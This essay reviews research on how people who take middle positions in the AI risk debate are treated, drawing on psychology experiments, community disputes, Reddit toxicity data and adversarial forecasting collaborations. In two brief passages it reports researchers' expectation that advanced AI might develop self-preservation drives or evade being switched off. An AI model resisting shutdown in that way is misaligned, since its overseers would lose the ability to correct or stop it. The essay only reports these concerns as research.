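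Most of the distrust disappeared when the neutrality seemed sincere. A politician who wouldn't take a side on border security scored 3.04 for trustworthiness. When participants learned that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral, she scored 5.02, about the same as for open opposition. In another experiment, a new acquaintance who was neutral on the gun debate earned more trust by citing good arguments on both sides than by giving no reason, and seemed better informed than one who openly disagreed.

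Gabrielle Adams, Rachel Ruttan and Katherine DeCelles found a similar penalty in eleven other studies, which Kelly (2026) describes in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*. In one, 600 people rated the morality of a colleague who supported, opposed or was neutral about increasing immigration. They rated the neutral colleague as poorly as one who disagreed with them. This is consistent with the result for the sincere politician, who also did no better than an open opponent.

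According to Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral*, participants rated people who opted out of the conversation altogether as highly as people who agreed with them. This is harder to reconcile with Silver and Shaw's finding that staying out of the conversation damages trust. The two teams measured different things, morality and trustworthiness, and small differences in wording may matter a lot.

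The suspicion has some basis. When Adams and her colleagues asked people what they would say about affirmative action in a conversation at work, 59 percent said they would claim to be neutral, but only 23 percent were privately neutral. Even if everyone who was neutral would have said so, about three in five of those claims would have been false.

Most middle positions on AI make definite choices. Buterin says which technologies he wants to speed up and when he would accept a pause, and Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for powerful models. So research on people with mixed views may be more relevant. Siev, Philipp-Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Endorsing both sides, pleasing neither*, found that people who express ambivalence about a political issue can suffer socially for it. Dolan (2024), in *New psychology research reveals the surprising cost of political ambivalence*, points out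 that such people might have expected their nuance to bring the two sides together.

### How well the findings fit the AI debate

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers who spent a few minutes judging a stranger, often an imaginary one. But many people in the AI debate know one another, read long essays and can ask what an author meant. Narayanan and Kapoor found moderated conversations with their opponents much more productive than written replies, which suggests some of the hostility or confusion comes from the written format.

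The AI debate also differs in subject from most of the experiments, which used political issues on which Americans have long had firm loyalties, such as guns and immigration. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns forecasts, which events can prove wrong. But campaigners who think that everyone may die, or that caution will lead to millions of deaths, probably feel at least as strongly as the students who watched the news from Beirut.

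Someone could test the hostile media effect on AI fairly easily by showing the same news report to members of a group that campaigns for a pause and to followers of e/acc. To test for contrast, researchers would also have each reader place an essay and their own view on the same scale, then compare those answers with the author's own placement of the essay. Until someone does this, existing experiments can suggest explanations for a hostile reply, but they can't show why any particular critic wrote one.

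### "Both sides attack it, so it must be right"

Criticism from both sides is only weak evidence that a middle view is right if mistaken middle views attract it almost as often as correct ones. People in the middle who take comfort from such criticism should then take only a little. Suppose there are 100 correct middle views and 100 mistaken ones, and both sides attack 80 of the correct views and 70 of the mistaken ones. Of the 150 views under attack, 80 are correct, or about 53 percent. Someone who began with even odds that a view was correct should therefore become only about three percentage points more confident on learning that both sides attack it.

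These figures are invented, but there is no obvious reason to expect a much larger difference between the two rates. Contrast and suspicion can turn people against a correct view or a mistaken one, and mistaken views might even attract more attacks because they give critics more to object to. If the two rates were swapped, attack from both sides would lower the chance that a view is correct from 50 to 47 percent. It would raise that chance to 80 percent only if critics attacked correct views four times as often as mistaken ones.

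If attacks from both sides are evidence for a view, their absence is evidence against it. In the example, 20 correct views and 30 mistaken ones are not attacked from both sides, so a view in that group has only a 40 percent chance of being correct. By that reasoning, the praise both camps gave d/acc in 2023 was evidence against it, which few of its supporters would accept.

A position can also attract critics on both sides very easily. If a debate has supporters at each of eleven positions, numbered 0 to 10, and they all criticize every position but their own, the nine positions from 1 to 9 have critics on both sides. At most one of those nine can be exactly right.

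An author may also overestimate how hostile readers are. Vallone and colleagues point out that partisans who are satisfied with news coverage rarely write in to say so. The same is probably true of essay readers, so a writer with a hundred angry replies may have thousands of readers who mostly agreed.

The content of the criticism is much better evidence than the fact that it comes from both sides. When people with very different politics independently find the same fault, the author has more reason to worry. People who were otherwise sympathetic to d/acc kept asking who would pay for it, and that question would be just as hard to answer if accelerationists asked it too. Opposite complaints are less informative. If one critic says a forecast is ten years too early and another says it is ten years too late, one of them may be right, but not both.

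### Does the truth lie in between?

A related mistake is to assume that the truth usually lies between two opposing views. Suppose one engineer says a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, and another, who has inspected it, says 10. Compromising by driving a 25-tonne lorry across would be disastrous. A 2025 study of neutrality gives slavery before the American Civil War as a moral example, since a neutral attitude towards it was clearly not the best one.

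The midpoint also depends on where the two sides stand. If one camp puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and the other at 50, the midpoint is 25.5 percent. If the second camp then raises its figure to 90, the midpoint becomes 45.5 percent, even if nobody has learned anything about AI. A person who always chooses the midpoint gives both camps a reason to exaggerate.

Some people are drawn to the middle for its own sake. Vaughan-Johnston, Fowlie and colleagues (2025), in *The Preference for Attitude Neutrality*, studied this preference in 1,873 people across several samples. In one experiment, about 240 participants read the same favourable message about "lemphurs", a subject new to them, but the researchers described its writer as either moderate or extreme. People who strongly preferred neutrality found the message less persuasive when the writer was described as extreme, and thought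 the writer less moral and less competent. The label made little difference to people with a weak preference for neutrality.

The participants who most valued neutrality formed clearly negative opinions of lemphurs after reading the "extreme" message, so their dislike of extremes had made them less neutral. They also tended to score low on intellectual humility. People who liked to hear both sides of an argument tended to be humbler, but they held stronger opinions than others and felt less torn, so liking to hear both sides is different from holding a middle position.

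Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, and most participants in two of their three main studies were young women, so the size of the effect could differ in other groups. But the experiment suggests that the word "moderate" can lead readers to give a writer undeserved trust, just as contrast can reduce their support for a writer.

Dismissing a view because it is moderate is the opposite mistake. A critic may call it fence-sitting or cowardice without saying which part is false. Sometimes the truth is in between. In early March 2020, the World Health Organization reported that about 3.4 percent of people with confirmed Covid had died, while some commentators compared the disease to seasonal flu, which kills roughly 0.1 percent. Later estimates for rich countries before vaccination were mostly between 0.5 and 1 percent. But researchers reached those estimates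 by testing blood for infections that doctors had missed, and they would have been right to report a figure below 0.1 percent or above 3.4 percent if the tests had shown one.

### When splitting the difference works

Averaging is often sensible when people estimate the same quantity and make different mistakes. If a job takes 100 days and two people guessed 80 and 130, they were off by 20 and 30 days, but their average guess, 105, is off by only 5. Averaging helps less when both guesses are too high. With guesses of 110 and 130, the average is off by 20 days, halfway between the two errors of 10 and 30. An average can be worse than the better guess, but its error is never larger than the average of the two errors.

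The same reasoning supports averaging the dates that three *AI 2027* authors gave for strong AGI. Their median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 average to about 2033. The gain in accuracy is probably small, because the three worked together and share many assumptions, and are therefore likely to make similar mistakes.

Averaging works badly when the disagreement is about causes. If one theory implies that AI will transform the economy in 3 years and another implies that it will take 40, the average is 21.5 years, a timeline neither theory supports. A government that prepared for the average would be 18.5 years late if the first theory were right and 18.5 years early if the second were.

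A person who is still unsure which theory is right might give each even odds and compare how well different policies would do under each. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Policy | If AI takes off quickly | If AI spreads slowly | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on AI | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| No limits | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Weak limits | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Incident reporting and better defences | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

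Weak limits do worst here, despite looking like the natural compromise, because they delay useful products without stopping a fast takeoff. This result depends on the numbers. If half the restrictions gave half the protection and caused half the delay, weak limits would score 4 and 5.5, and their average of 4.75 would fall between the scores for strict limits and no limits. They would beat both only if the first few restrictions did most of the good or the last few did most of the harm.

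The policy in the last row does best in this example because it is useful under both theories. Narayanan and Kapoor look for shared policies for a similar reason. In their September 2025 guide, they say that agreement on policy matters more than agreement on beliefs. They add that even the relatively easy measures will be very hard to carry out, and that if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for the radical ones.

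### In the middle of what?

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that combining "AI as normal technology" with *AI 2027* risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They regard each as a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence support one another. They conclude that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale.

The warning makes sense when someone keeps a conclusion but rejects the premise behind it. Suppose a reader believes that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and be able to talk officials out of any rule that gets in its way. She can't simply adopt Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that the economy will take decades to change, because they base it on obstacles she thinks will disappear. She would need another reason to expect slow change, such as an energy shortage or the time experiments take.

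Many other combinations of views are consistent. Thompson, for example, accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but not their view of government action, and the joint essay in Asterisk combines parts of both worldviews. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts have a mixed record so far, so events haven't shown them to be entirely wrong either.

Their warning that mixing worldviews produces a muddle is compatible with their suggestion that "AI as normal technology" may already be the middle ground, because the two statements involve different comparisons. There may be few coherent positions between their essay and *AI 2027*, but their essay can still lie between *AI 2027* and the view of critics such as Watters, who doubts that AI works as advertised.

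D/acc also has more than one position. Buterin is between the camps on how fast to build AI, much closer to the doom-leaning camp on whether AI could kill everyone, and closer to the accelerationists on the danger of giving one institution control over AI. Whether he is a moderate therefore depends on the question and, for the pace of AI development, on the year, because he took a more cautious position in 2025 than in 2023.

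## How have AI communities treated people who argue from the middle?

The experiments suggest how opposed groups might treat a moderate. It is harder to find out how people in the AI debate have treated moderates, partly because "attack" can mean very different things.

Someone who criticizes an argument explains what is wrong with it, for example that nobody will pay for Buterin's air filters. Someone who attacks motive or competence calls the person a "doomer", a "decel", naive or greedy. A social cost is something people lose because of their views, such as a job, a grant, an invitation or a friendship.

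Social penalties mostly happen in private, so they are harder to verify than criticism and insults, which are mostly public. For example, a funder who turns down an application rarely gives the applicant's opinions as the reason, and the applicant can seldom prove that they were.

| Who | Main response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Criticism of his arguments, along with a lot of praise | Good: long published replies and interviews |
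| Narayanan and Kapoor | Criticism of their arguments, with an occasional charge such as "hubris" | Good: published replies |
| Anthropic | Criticism of its conduct and attacks on its motives | Good: a signed public statement |
| Former AI company employees who warn about AI | Attacks on motive, mostly about who pays for the warnings | Fair: one watchdog's account of social media posts |

None of these cases includes a well-documented social cost. Buterin said he felt "ideologically homeless", but people close to both camps kept interviewing him.

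### Labels and charges of cowardice

Attacks on people's motives began before most of the middle positions existed. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how critics of the 2023 open letters accused well-known signers of trying to shut out competitors for financial gain. Some AI ethics researchers called the signers "Doomers", and one critic, Bryson, called the Center for AI Safety's statement "openly regulatory interference". That statement proposes no regulation, so the accusation is about what its backers supposedly wanted. The accusation might fit the AI company heads who signed, but it fits the academic signers much less well.

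Moderates inside the doom-leaning camp are instead accused of cowardice. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that many people in his community were "far too cowardly" in how they communicated, especially about policy. He gave the example of friends who had helped draft SB-1047, whom he had advised to make the bill much more explicit about the threat of extinction.

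Soares argues that people respond well to blunt warnings, and he cites the reception of his own book as evidence. But the word "cowardly" implies that moderates privately agree with him and are afraid to admit it. In the discussion of *A case for courage*, one reader replied that they did not believe everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence. They thought a person could say just as confidently that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. Milder language accurately expresses that view.

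### Bostrom's worry about too much alarm

Nick Bostrom helped make the danger of superintelligence a serious subject, so people noticed when he qualified his view. In an interview with the website UnHerd in late 2023, he spent about four-fifths of the time warning about AI, and he still thought the world was not worried enough. But near the end, he said there was a small chance that fear would go too far and people would never build advanced AI, which he would consider a tragedy. He added that AI could help humanity survive other dangers, and he expressed some regret that his work had focused so heavily on the risks.

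People who wanted faster AI development circulated the last part of Bostrom's remarks. One posted a transcript with an introduction that greatly overstated his change of mind, and another announced that he had "broken ranks". Some welcomed him as one of their own. Andreessen's entire response was "FFS", an expression of exasperation.

People who shared Bostrom's fears mostly agreed with him. Yudkowsky himself had said that never building advanced AI would be a tragedy. The main disagreement was about how much more alarm governments would need before taking adequate precautions. Bostrom thought somewhat more, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought a great deal more. One blogger on the worried side was puzzled by Bostrom's regret, but he was irritated with the people who had exaggerated it.

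Bostrom met some misrepresentation but little hostility from his own side. Accelerationists took his remark about the right amount of worry to mean he had changed sides. The evidence comes mostly from one sympathetic blogger's collection of reactions. Bostrom was also too well known to ignore or quietly exclude, so a graduate student who said the same thing might have been treated differently.

### Newport's account of anger

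Cal Newport, a computer scientist, regards AI as a technology like any other, a position similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he writes that he and others who cover AI often meet people who have an "evangelical conviction" that superintelligence is imminent and who fall back on "dismissal or anger when questioned".

Newport cites Ezra Klein's interview with Yudkowsky about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Klein asked about critics, including Newport, who thought AI progress was stalling. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". Newport took this to mean that only the original believers could join the discussion.

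A commenter on Newport's website thought Newport had misunderstood Yudkowsky. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky meant people who had only recently heard of AI and assumed that if large language models fell short, no other method could succeed. On that reading, the remark is still rude, but it rests on the argument that researchers have changed methods before and could do so again.

Newport's main analogy compared talk of controlling superintelligence to a lecture on fences for cloned dinosaurs. The commenter, who works on AI safety and doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, replied that the lecture would be perfectly sensible if thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning dinosaurs and some founders of the field feared extinction. Another reader thanked the commenter and found this convincing.

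Newport's account is weak evidence of widespread anger, because his only specific example may be a misunderstanding and the believers who replied to him on his site were patient. He also questions his opponents' state of mind, suggesting that the release of ChatGPT let them see themselves as potential saviours of humanity. His complaint that Yudkowsky never explained how superintelligence would come about may be true of the interview, but MIRI has published such an argument.

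### What dissent has cost people

The most detailed account of social consequences comes from two early-career researchers who criticized research on existential risk in general. In a paper published around the end of 2021, they argued that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method. One of them wrote on the effective altruism movement's forum that they had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over the paper. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. By their account, some senior scholars tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending the field's main donors.

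The authors admitted that they did not know whether those donors would have punished anyone. They also reported that many members of the movement engaged carefully with the paper, and that others thanked them privately but asked not to be named. This testimony is specific and first-hand, but it comes from only one side. It also concerns critics of a field's methods, not people with a middle position on AI, so it is better evidence of what could happen to a moderate than of what usually happens.

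Barnett writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that a prominent member of the effective altruism community called him a "sellout and traitor" on X because he had co-founded an AI startup. Other members disputed whether she was "prominent" in a way that made her a representative of the community. A public insult is easier to verify than a lost grant, but Barnett reported no loss of work or money. He also may not count as a moderate, since he questions the case for slowing AI down at all.

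Others have reported milder pressure or none. One forum participant felt pressure to accept that Soares had refuted another researcher's method of estimating AI risk, but wanted to treat his objection as one consideration among several. A participant who leans towards scepticism about extinction wrote that others had not unfairly maligned or censored their views much, but had largely ignored their arguments.

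Another participant in that discussion pointed out that people at either end of a range feel pressure to moderate. If most members of a group want a minimum wage of $15 an hour, someone who wants $0 and someone who wants $40 will both feel out of place. But a group's middle can be far from the middle of the public debate. A person who puts the risk of extinction at 3 percent may seem complacent among people who say 30 percent and alarmist among people who say zero.

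### Why a junior researcher risks more

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues study how people enter AI safety and stay in it. They examine online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these activities hold together a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the community's forums, takes its career advice and ends up building language models at a technology company.

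In Ahmed and her colleagues' account, the student's friends, reading and job all come through one network. This suggests why dissent could be risky, though the researchers did not measure what happens to dissenters. When someone posted the paper's abstract on LessWrong, one of the network's central forums, commenters mainly complained that its paragraphs were too long.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field where money and personal life overlap closely. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on the arrival of very powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers often live with, work with and date one another. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research group, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.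 Such a system can disadvantage dissenters without anyone punishing them, if fewer people recommend them.

AI companies push people in the other direction. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke to Transformer anonymously for fear of professional retaliation, described a large team of policy, legal and communications staff who checked research for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Some scholars think the industry's influence reaches universities too. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

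The best-known moderates have much less to lose. Narayanan is a professor at Princeton, and Buterin is rich enough to fund his own projects. If people with less security mostly stay quiet, the visible cases will make dissent look safer than it is.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 10 secure people and 90 junior researchers hold moderate views, and that 5 percent of the secure people and 30 percent of the junior ones would lose a job or a grant if they spoke out. If 8 of the secure people and 9 of the junior ones speak, an observer will see about 3 losses among 17 speakers, or 18 percent. If all 100 had spoken, the rate would have been 27.5 percent. The observer will also miss the harm to the 81 junior researchers from keeping their opinions to themselves.

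Selection can also make the problem look worse than it is, because people who lost friends over a paper have more reason to write about it than people whose colleagues didn't care. Only a survey of moderates at every career stage, covering what they said and what happened next, could show which effect is larger.

### How divided are the researchers?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of belief. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

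The clusters are correlations between answers, so not everyone fits neatly into one. In the same survey, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Agreeing with both can reasonably be described as a middle position, and it may be fairly common among people who build AI.

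Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts. He concludes that the AI safety field should explain its ideas better. That may help, but people who find a risk implausible also have less reason to read about it. Only about 10 percent of the people he contacted replied, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

People on the doom-leaning side also disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with 17 safety experts, found more disagreement among them than outsiders might expect. The interviewer asked them to give their own views as far as possible rather than defer to others, which suggests that deference is common enough to be a problem.

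AI researchers are also divided between those who work on safety and those who work on ethics, who mostly study present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If two groups were the same size and people chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50 percent. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields.

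A few people therefore do most of the work of connecting the two fields, which would drift further apart if those people gave up. But people who don't write papers together may simply have different training, rather than being hostile to each other. The fields also overlap more than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and about half of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

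### Abuse online

Ordinary users of online forums can be much harsher than researchers. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 931,640 Reddit posts about AI from November 2022 to June 2026. They used a language model to label posts as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that they were likely to make someone leave the discussion. In forums devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0 percent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 percent in general AI forums.

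In a sample that people also labelled, about a quarter of the posts that the model flagged as toxic were not, and it missed about a fifth of the toxic posts. These errors roughly cancel out in the total and are far too small to explain the gap.

Two of the forums included both supporters and opponents of AI. About a quarter of the posts there were toxic. Roughly 40 percent of those targeted supporters, and roughly 40 percent targeted opponents. The toxicity rate was slightly lower than in the one-sided forums, but the difference could be due to chance.

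Zhang and colleagues had no separate category for moderates, so their figures can't show whether people in the middle get more abuse or less. They also left out comments, where many replies to a moderate would appear. Much of their material is about AI-generated art rather than extinction or the speed of development. But they did find that moderators of an anti-AI forum used automated accounts to ban pro-AI users, and that a member of a pro-AI forum later suggested a similar ban on members of anti-AI forums. Such bans could easily affect people in the middle, because someone who took part in both kinds of forum could lose access to one without having insulted anybody.

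### Do moderate views get less attention?

An article in Quartz argues that predictions of salvation and extinction drown out researchers who expect something in between. It suggests a financial reason, since a technology that takes decades to pay off does not help a company raise billions this quarter. The argument is plausible, but the article gives no data, and its main example of neglect, "AI as Normal Technology", is an odd choice because newspapers and magazines covered that essay widely.

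In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and only 16 neutral ones (about 8 percent). The neutral share was 15 percent for jobs and 34 percent for human relationships.

The low figure for existential risk suggests that guests who discuss it rarely leave the question open. It doesn't show that middle positions are rare, because a moderate can reach a definite conclusion. For example, Yann LeCun thinks gradual development and countermeasures can manage the risks, and Koçak and her colleagues count that view as optimistic. The host also chooses the guests, and he may prefer people with strong opinions.

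Moderate views of AI do appear in the news. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a news study that identified "balanced risks" as one of four main narratives, alongside existential risk, effective accelerationism and immediate harms to society. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), another study of international reporting on AI, societal risks accounted for about half of the articles and existential risks for about 7 percent. Outlets on the political left and right fringes covered AI risks more than centrist ones did, but they gave the different kinds of risk similar priority. It may be harder for moderate views to get attention on podcasts and social media, but nobody seems to have compared the audiences.

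In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe another way moderates could be overlooked. They argue that when safety and ethics researchers try to discredit each other, newcomers find animosity where they expected disagreement, and careful or uncertain positions get crowded out. They did not measure this effect, but they analysed 3,550 papers and found that the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so there is room for people who want to work on both.

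### Formats that have helped

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most ambitious attempt to get the two sides to understand each other. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, to work together for eight weeks. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents investigate their disagreement together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

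Among worried participants, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end. Among sceptics, it rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. Some of that small movement had other causes, as three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk.

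The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could act autonomously and avoid being switched off. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 percentage points, or 5 percent. Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct.

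By the end of the exercise, though, each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups were also closer on a broader question, with median estimates of 30 and 40 percent for the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. One participant thought the same policies were needed whether the chance that most of humanity would die was 1 percent or 25 percent. But the organizers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the experiment could not show how either group would have treated someone in the middle.

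Small changes of mind are normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought both theories had become more precise.

Koçak and her colleagues found that about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements over existential risk concerned forecasts or causes, and only 11 percent concerned values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence can narrow disputes of this kind, which is a reason to keep trying to resolve them. Koçak and her colleagues warn that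 this may change if opinions about AI become part of people's identity.

Moderated conversation takes much less time than adversarial collaboration. Narayanan and Kapoor say their eight to ten conversations succeeded partly because everyone can edit the discussion before publication. This makes it easier to ask questions that might sound stupid. In a podcast discussion with one of them, Kokotajlo conceded that his 2021 predictions about AI's effects on society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction, although his technical predictions had been remarkably accurate. People rarely concede that much in a written rebuttal. The two sides' joint essay also came out of a live workshop.

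The evidence for this format comes from people who enjoyed it and whose opponents were willing to talk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend similar methods for safety and ethics researchers, including debates, workshops for opponents and joint attempts to find flaws in AI systems. They say participants should not hide disagreements they cannot resolve. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarized arguments into work on specific strategies. None of these proposals has been tested in a controlled study.

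A good conversation also does little for a junior researcher whose main worry is the next grant. After the critique of existential-risk research appeared, one of effective altruism's leaders apologized for what its authors had gone through and offered to fund more critical work, including criticism of the movement's own ideas. Funding addresses that worry more directly than a debate does. But a critic who accepts the money still depends on the people they are criticizing, which is why the critique had called for whistleblower protection and a wider range of funders.
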